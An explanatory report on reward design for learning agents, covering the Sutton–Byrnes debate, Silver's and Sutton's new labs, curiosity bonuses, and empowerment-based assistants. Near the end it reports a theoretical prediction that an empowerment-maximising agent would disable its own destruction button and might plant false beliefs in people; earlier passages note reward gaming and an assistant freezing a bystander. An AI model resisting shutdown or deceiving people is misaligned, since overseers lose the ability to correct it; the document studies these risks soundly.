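Byrnes takes the opposing view, that people should make sure an advanced AI cares about them before they build it. He compares building one that doesn't to the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. Both sides could have gained from trade, but Europeans gained even more by killing or enslaving people and taking their property. But working adults could take everything that belongs to their pets and frail parents, and they don't, because they like having those pets and parents around. Byrnes wants AI to be like those adults. He thinks Sutton overlooks this option by treating the choice as either building superintelligence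 as fast as possible or banning it forever under a world dictatorship.

Sutton's comparison with human society is weakest where it assumes a balance of power, since people with different goals get along partly because no one person can overpower all the others. The moral argument about slavery is stronger, but designers can't use it to choose a reward. An agent that will later choose its own goals still has to start with a reward or a rule for choosing, and its builders pick that starting point. Someone could believe that a sufficiently advanced AI deserves freedom and still want its builders to pick with great care.

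### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each started a company to pursue learning from experience. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe. The British government's Sovereign AI fund is an investor.

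*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two partners at the investment firm Sequoia, describes the planned system as a "superlearner" that would discover everything through its own experience, from basic movements to major intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), Huang also says that one reason for backing Silver is that simulations are becoming more sophisticated. If the agent learns in simulations, its mistakes will do little harm, but people will have to build the simulated worlds and decide what earns a reward in them.

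Ineffable does not appear to have said publicly where those rewards will come from. Silver's chapter with Sutton indicates what he thought in 2025 but does not describe the company's system. In June, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Ineffable as having "grand ambitions and no product". Silver's successes at DeepMind were on problems where a game's rules or a proof checker determined whether the system had succeeded, so they are much weaker evidence of what he can achieve with goals like fitness.

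Sutton founded Oak Lab in July with Khurram Javed, a former student. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that they want to build an agent that keeps learning as it works and uses about 20 watts. Unlike Huang, who is enthusiastic about simulations, they argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is far more complex than any simulator, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake". In a separate project, a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, Sutton's non-profit institute is developing robots sturdy enough to survive months of physical trial and error.

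Sutton has said more than Silver about what would drive his agents. His design, OaK, is short for Options and Knowledge, where an option is a learned skill. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* gives the steps:

1. The agent constructs a feature of its experience, such as whether a cupboard is open.
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an option that does so.
4. It learns a model of what happens when it uses the option.
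5. It plans with that model.

In a July talk, Sutton said that the agent should define all of its own subproblems, as 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. But he also described the agent as learning from actions, observations and reward. A main reward still determines what the subproblems are for. He acknowledged that nobody can build OaK yet, and that artificial general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or 20 years.

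On the day of the talk, Sutton also told 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that letting an agent measure its own learning progress and use it as an internal reward would be transformative. He compared this to a baby who plays with a toy until there is nothing more to learn from it, then gets bored and moves on. That reward alone would not stop a household robot from dropping plates to learn how they break. Sutton did not say in the interview whether an Oak Lab agent would also have a reward that people chose.

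## Combining human-chosen goals with self-generated rewards

People can choose an agent's goal and still let the agent compute some of its own rewards. The simplest way is to add a curiosity bonus to a task reward. An agent can also explore before anyone tells it the goal, or train on an internal reward that the designer selected because it leads to the right results. A fourth approach rewards the agent for increasing what a person can do, regardless of that person's goals.

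### Adding a curiosity bonus to a task

The RND agents that beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge trained on a mixture of two rewards:

r = r_task + λ × r_bonus

The number λ sets how much the bonus counts. If the bonus lasts, it can change which action is best.

Suppose a robot has ten steps and two possible actions. Loading a cup gives a task reward of 1 and no bonus, because the robot can already predict the result. Pressing the remote control of a randomly flickering television gives no task reward, but a bonus of 0.25 every time. If the bonus is multiplied by λ = 5, each press is worth 1.25. Ten presses then give 12.5 and ten cups give 10, so the robot maximizes its total reward by pressing the remote at every step.

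Any λ below 4 would fix this example, but the best value differs between tasks and can change during training, as Chen, Hong and colleagues point out in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022). In their tests, the RND bonus that helps in Montezuma's Revenge made agents worse at the game James Bond.

One remedy, used by a method called PIES, is to fade the bonus out by multiplying it by a number that falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training. If the decline takes 1,000 episodes, then after 200 episodes the robot gets less reward for pressing the remote control than for loading a cup, and it has the rest of its training to learn to load cups.

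Another remedy uses potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged because the extra rewards cancel out. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts intrinsic rewards to this form. In effect, the agent collects bonuses during an episode and loses them all at the last step. The robot that watched television ends with 12.5 − 12.5 = 0, while the one that loaded cups still has 10.

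*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both remedies in Montezuma's Revenge, and neither did better than the plain RND bonus. Deducting the bonuses later makes their expected total the same whatever the agent does, so an agent that has learned to expect the deduction has little reason to explore. The paper's own method, ADOPS, changes the bonus only when it would alter which action is best for the task. In the kitchen, it would cut the value of a press from 1.25 to just under 1. ADOPS beat plain RND, but its guarantee holds only if the agent knows how much task reward each action can lead to. In practice the agent has only estimates, which may be poor early on, when it most needs to explore.

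Chen and colleagues' method, EIPO, adjusts the balance automatically. It trains one policy on the task reward alone and another on the mixture. If the second policy earns less task reward than the first, EIPO gives the task reward more weight. EIPO matched the better of the two standard approaches in both Montezuma's Revenge and James Bond, and Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across 61 Atari games.

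All these methods still need people to supply the whole task reward, and they preserve any flaws in it. An agent playing CoastRunners with a perfectly corrected curiosity bonus would still earn the most reward by circling in the lagoon.

### Exploring first and learning the goal later

An agent can also explore without any task reward and learn the goal afterwards from a small number of labels. Successor features make the second stage cheap. They are the feature expectations from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, computed separately for each state and action: ψ(s, a) is the discounted total of each feature that the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, the expected return is

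Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a)

The agent can learn ψ without knowing w. After people score a few situations, the agent fits w to their scores and picks the best policy it already has.

Suppose the two features are cups loaded into a dishwasher and cups broken. While exploring, a robot has learned one policy that loads 3 cups and breaks none, another that loads 4 and breaks 1, and a third that loads none and breaks 5. The owner assigns a score of 1 to each loaded cup and −5 to each broken cup. Ignoring discounting, the three policies have returns of 3, −1 and −25, so the robot picks the first without further practice.

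Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019) tested this approach on Atari games in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*. Their agents practised for 250 million steps without the score, using an intrinsic reward similar to DIAYN's, and then received the score for 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. They reached human-level performance in 12 games. The scored steps equalled only 0.04 percent of the unscored steps, a large saving in labels. But the labels came from the games, so the experiment did not measure how much human time the method would save. A person would have to supply about 15 times as many labels as in the largest schedule in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, although many would be zeros.

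A few demonstrations could replace the scores, since inverse reinforcement learning can also estimate w. Either way, the goal has to be expressible in the features the agent learned. If those features don't distinguish clean cups from dirty ones, no choice of w will make the robot load only the dirty ones. The robot also explores before it knows what its owner dislikes, so it may break cups while exploring.

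### Practising alone and learning from a teacher

A teacher can also get involved while the agent is still exploring. Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011), in *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstration*, designed a robot that alternates between practising goals it sets itself and learning from demonstrations. Their algorithm, SGIM-D, divides the possible goals into regions and measures how much the robot's ability is changing in each:

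interest = |total competence in older attempts − total competence in newer attempts| / number of attempts

Competence is 0 if the robot reaches its goal and more negative the further away it ends up. If four attempts in a region score −8, −6, −3 and −1, the first two sum to −14 and the last two to −4, so the region's interest is |−14 − (−4)| / 4, or 2.5. A region the robot can't reach might score −9 every time, which gives an interest of 0. The robot usually practises where interest is high, but sometimes chooses at random so that it doesn't overlook other regions.

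This works badly when the reachable goals are a small part of a huge space, because the robot may try many goals before it finds one it can get better at reaching. So at regular intervals a teacher demonstrates an action and its result, which is chosen at random from those the robot hasn't achieved. The robot imitates the action and adds the result to its record of possible goals. In a fishing task, Nguyen and colleagues found that SGIM-D gave the robot a wide range of skills and also made it better in particular areas.

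The researchers had the teacher help the robot on a fixed schedule to make it easier to compare algorithms. They thought the teacher's time would be better used if the robot got help only when it was stuck, but they did not test this. The robot would need to detect when it was stuck, and the teacher would have to be available.

An agent that asks for help also needs a rule for when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues designed a robot that asks its owner to compare options only while the information it expects to gain outweighs a penalty for asking. If the designer sets the penalty at 0.3 bits per question, the robot will ask a question expected to provide 0.5 bits but not one expected to provide 0.2.

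In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) make a more general case for combining teaching with self-chosen goals. They argue that an agent that decided everything for itself would be useless and perhaps dangerous. In their alternative, the agent still chooses its goals, but teaching affects which goals it can represent and how often it chooses each one. They compare this to guided play, in which a child explores freely and an adult steps in to make the exploration more productive.

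A person still has to give demonstrations, answer questions and notice when the agent is practising something harmful. In SGIM-D, a demonstration of loading a dishwasher would steer the robot towards similar goals. But the interest formula, like other rewards for learning progress, does not penalise harmful skills.

### Choosing an internal reward that serves the designer

The reward an agent learns from doesn't have to be the designer's measure of success. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, called that measure fitness and defined the best reward as the one whose use leads to the highest fitness:

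r* = the reward r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the full history of an agent that learns from r in an environment drawn from some range of environments, and F(h) is the fitness of that history.

The best reward can differ from fitness because agents have limited time and ability to learn. Suppose a robot has one day in a new kitchen, and fitness is the number of cups it loads into the dishwasher. A robot rewarded only for loading cups loads 4, because it takes most of the day to find the dishwasher. If it also gets a bonus of 0.2 for each new cupboard or door it opens, it loads 6. With a bonus of 2, it loads 3 because it keeps opening doors. The bonus of 0.2 works best, although the owner doesn't care about open doors. Singh and colleagues used an automated search to find such rewards in simulations, and agents given some of them achieved much higher fitness than agents rewarded directly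 for fitness.

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained a neural network to produce the internal reward. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A new agent learns from the network's rewards over a "lifetime" of many episodes.
2. The program adds up the task reward the agent earned during that lifetime.
3. The program adjusts the network so that agents trained on it will earn more.

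In small simulated worlds, the learned reward encouraged agents to explore until they found what the task rewarded and then keep returning to it. The reward also worked for other kinds of agents and when actions had different effects.

Silver and Sutton's proposed two-level scheme is similar, but it uses the user's satisfaction instead of fitness. Silver also worked on the 2020 project.

People still have to choose the measure of fitness and the training environments. The method also needs many lifetimes of practice, which are much easier to run in a simulation than in a real kitchen. If the fitness measure is wrong, the search will find a reward that promotes the wrong goal. Even if the measure is right, the internal reward has proved useful only in the environments the search covered. In a kitchen full of doors that lead nowhere, for example, a robot rewarded for opening doors might spend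 all day opening them.

### Rewarding an agent for giving a person options

An assistant may be able to help someone without working out what they want. Empowerment, the measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens, can also apply to a person. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added it to an assistant's reward:

R = R_original + c × (the person's empowerment)

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on empowerment. Suppose a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person, two lead to the same room, and the last leads to another room. Opening the small door adds nothing to the person's empowerment, and neither does opening a second door to the same room, so the robot only needs to open one door to each of the two rooms.

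In one simulation, four heavy blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid. The robot could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. Du and colleagues compared empowerment with inferring the goal from the person's movements:

| What the robot did | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
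| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal with every cell as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increased the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, so it never moved the block. The empowerment method avoided this problem, but the person took longer to reach the goal. Empowerment is therefore most useful when there are many possible goals or the goals are unknown.

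Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, with help from a computer copilot. The players landed 33 percent of the time when the copilot's reward included empowerment, and 17 percent when it did not. Calculating empowerment exactly was too slow, so the researchers used the spread of positions the lander could reach as a rough substitute. Both copilots were also rewarded for landing at the flags, so the result does not show that empowerment is enough by itself. When Du and colleagues made c too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

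*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that increasing a version of empowerment guarantees a minimum level of reward for the person, as long as they are Boltzmann-rational and the assistant looks far enough ahead. But the guarantee applies only to the average over many possible reward functions, so someone with an unusual goal could still get little help.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

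In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. For their method, Empower, they assume that writing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over how the program turns out. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and leave the decisions to the programmer.

To create a training example, Empower cuts a finished program at a random point. It then takes the longest stretch of text immediately after the cut whose total probability, according to a language model, stays above a threshold. Suppose the next three tokens each have a probability of 0.95, and the fourth, where the programmer chooses between algorithms, has a probability of 0.3. The total probability after each token is 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.26. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens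 and stop.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78 percent preferred Empower to an untrained version of the same model that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time. The programmers accepted 8.1 percent of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the untrained model's, and deleted less of the code they had accepted from Empower. However, Empower's suggestions were about half as long on average, so part of the benefit may have come from their length. In tests with a simulated programmer, Empower also beat models limited to 10 tokens, which suggests that where a suggestion ends also matters.

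Empower needs no ratings or tests, but it needs examples of people's writing. In these experiments, another language model wrote the programs, and all the tasks were competition problems. The method also accounts for only the next piece of text. An assistant that writes all the routine code might save a programmer time but eventually leave them less able to work without it.

Asking users whether they are satisfied may not reveal this problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that training for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's empowerment in the long run. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preserving someone's options has to include preserving their ability to develop their own beliefs and preferences. That ability would be much harder to measure than the number of rooms they can enter.

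### Options that nobody wants

Empowerment counts every distinguishable result, including those nobody cares about. Suppose an assistant can install one of two control panels. One reliably sets the kitchen wall to any of 1,024 colours, which gives 10 bits of empowerment. The other has eight buttons for useful jobs, which gives 3 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would install the colour panel. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that such a gap can be arbitrarily large, even when the panel with less empowerment would let the person achieve every goal they might have.

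An alternative is to count goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power as

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where C(g) is the discounted probability that the person would achieve goal g if they tried, and the sum covers a list of possible goals. Someone who can certainly achieve any of eight goals has 3 bits of power. The wall colours add nothing unless they are on the list.

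The assistant doesn't have to infer which goal a person has, but somebody has to give it a list of possible goals. It also needs a demonstrator model, meaning a model of what people would do to pursue each goal. An error in that model can make the assistant misjudge how much power people have.

### When one person's options reduce another's

An assistant that helps one person may get in someone else's way. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. The assistant trained only to help the user. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random. Each row covers 100 layouts.

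| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal, and in others it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. Empowering the user did less harm in every row, but still harmed the bystander in at least a quarter of layouts.

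They also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned less reward. There is also no agreed way to weight each person's empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to people with less power. In one version, the total for a group is

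P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I)

where the sum is over people. Two people with 2 bits each have a P of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, P is about −0.09, although the bits still add up to 4. In this version, no gain for one person can make up for taking another person's last bit when both start with one. A stronger setting extends this protection against gains by larger groups.

People therefore have to choose how much inequality matters, and some may reject such strong protection. Heitzig and Potham also expect side effects. In their simplified models, the agent usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because permanently losing its help would reduce people's power. Heitzig and Potham think the agent might also give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them coordinate. They present no experiments with real people or trained agents, so these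 are predictions from theory.

Their formula also does not specify who counts as a person. The designer of a household robot would have to decide whether to include guests, neighbours and small children, and whether a child's ability to reach the stove should count as power worth increasing.
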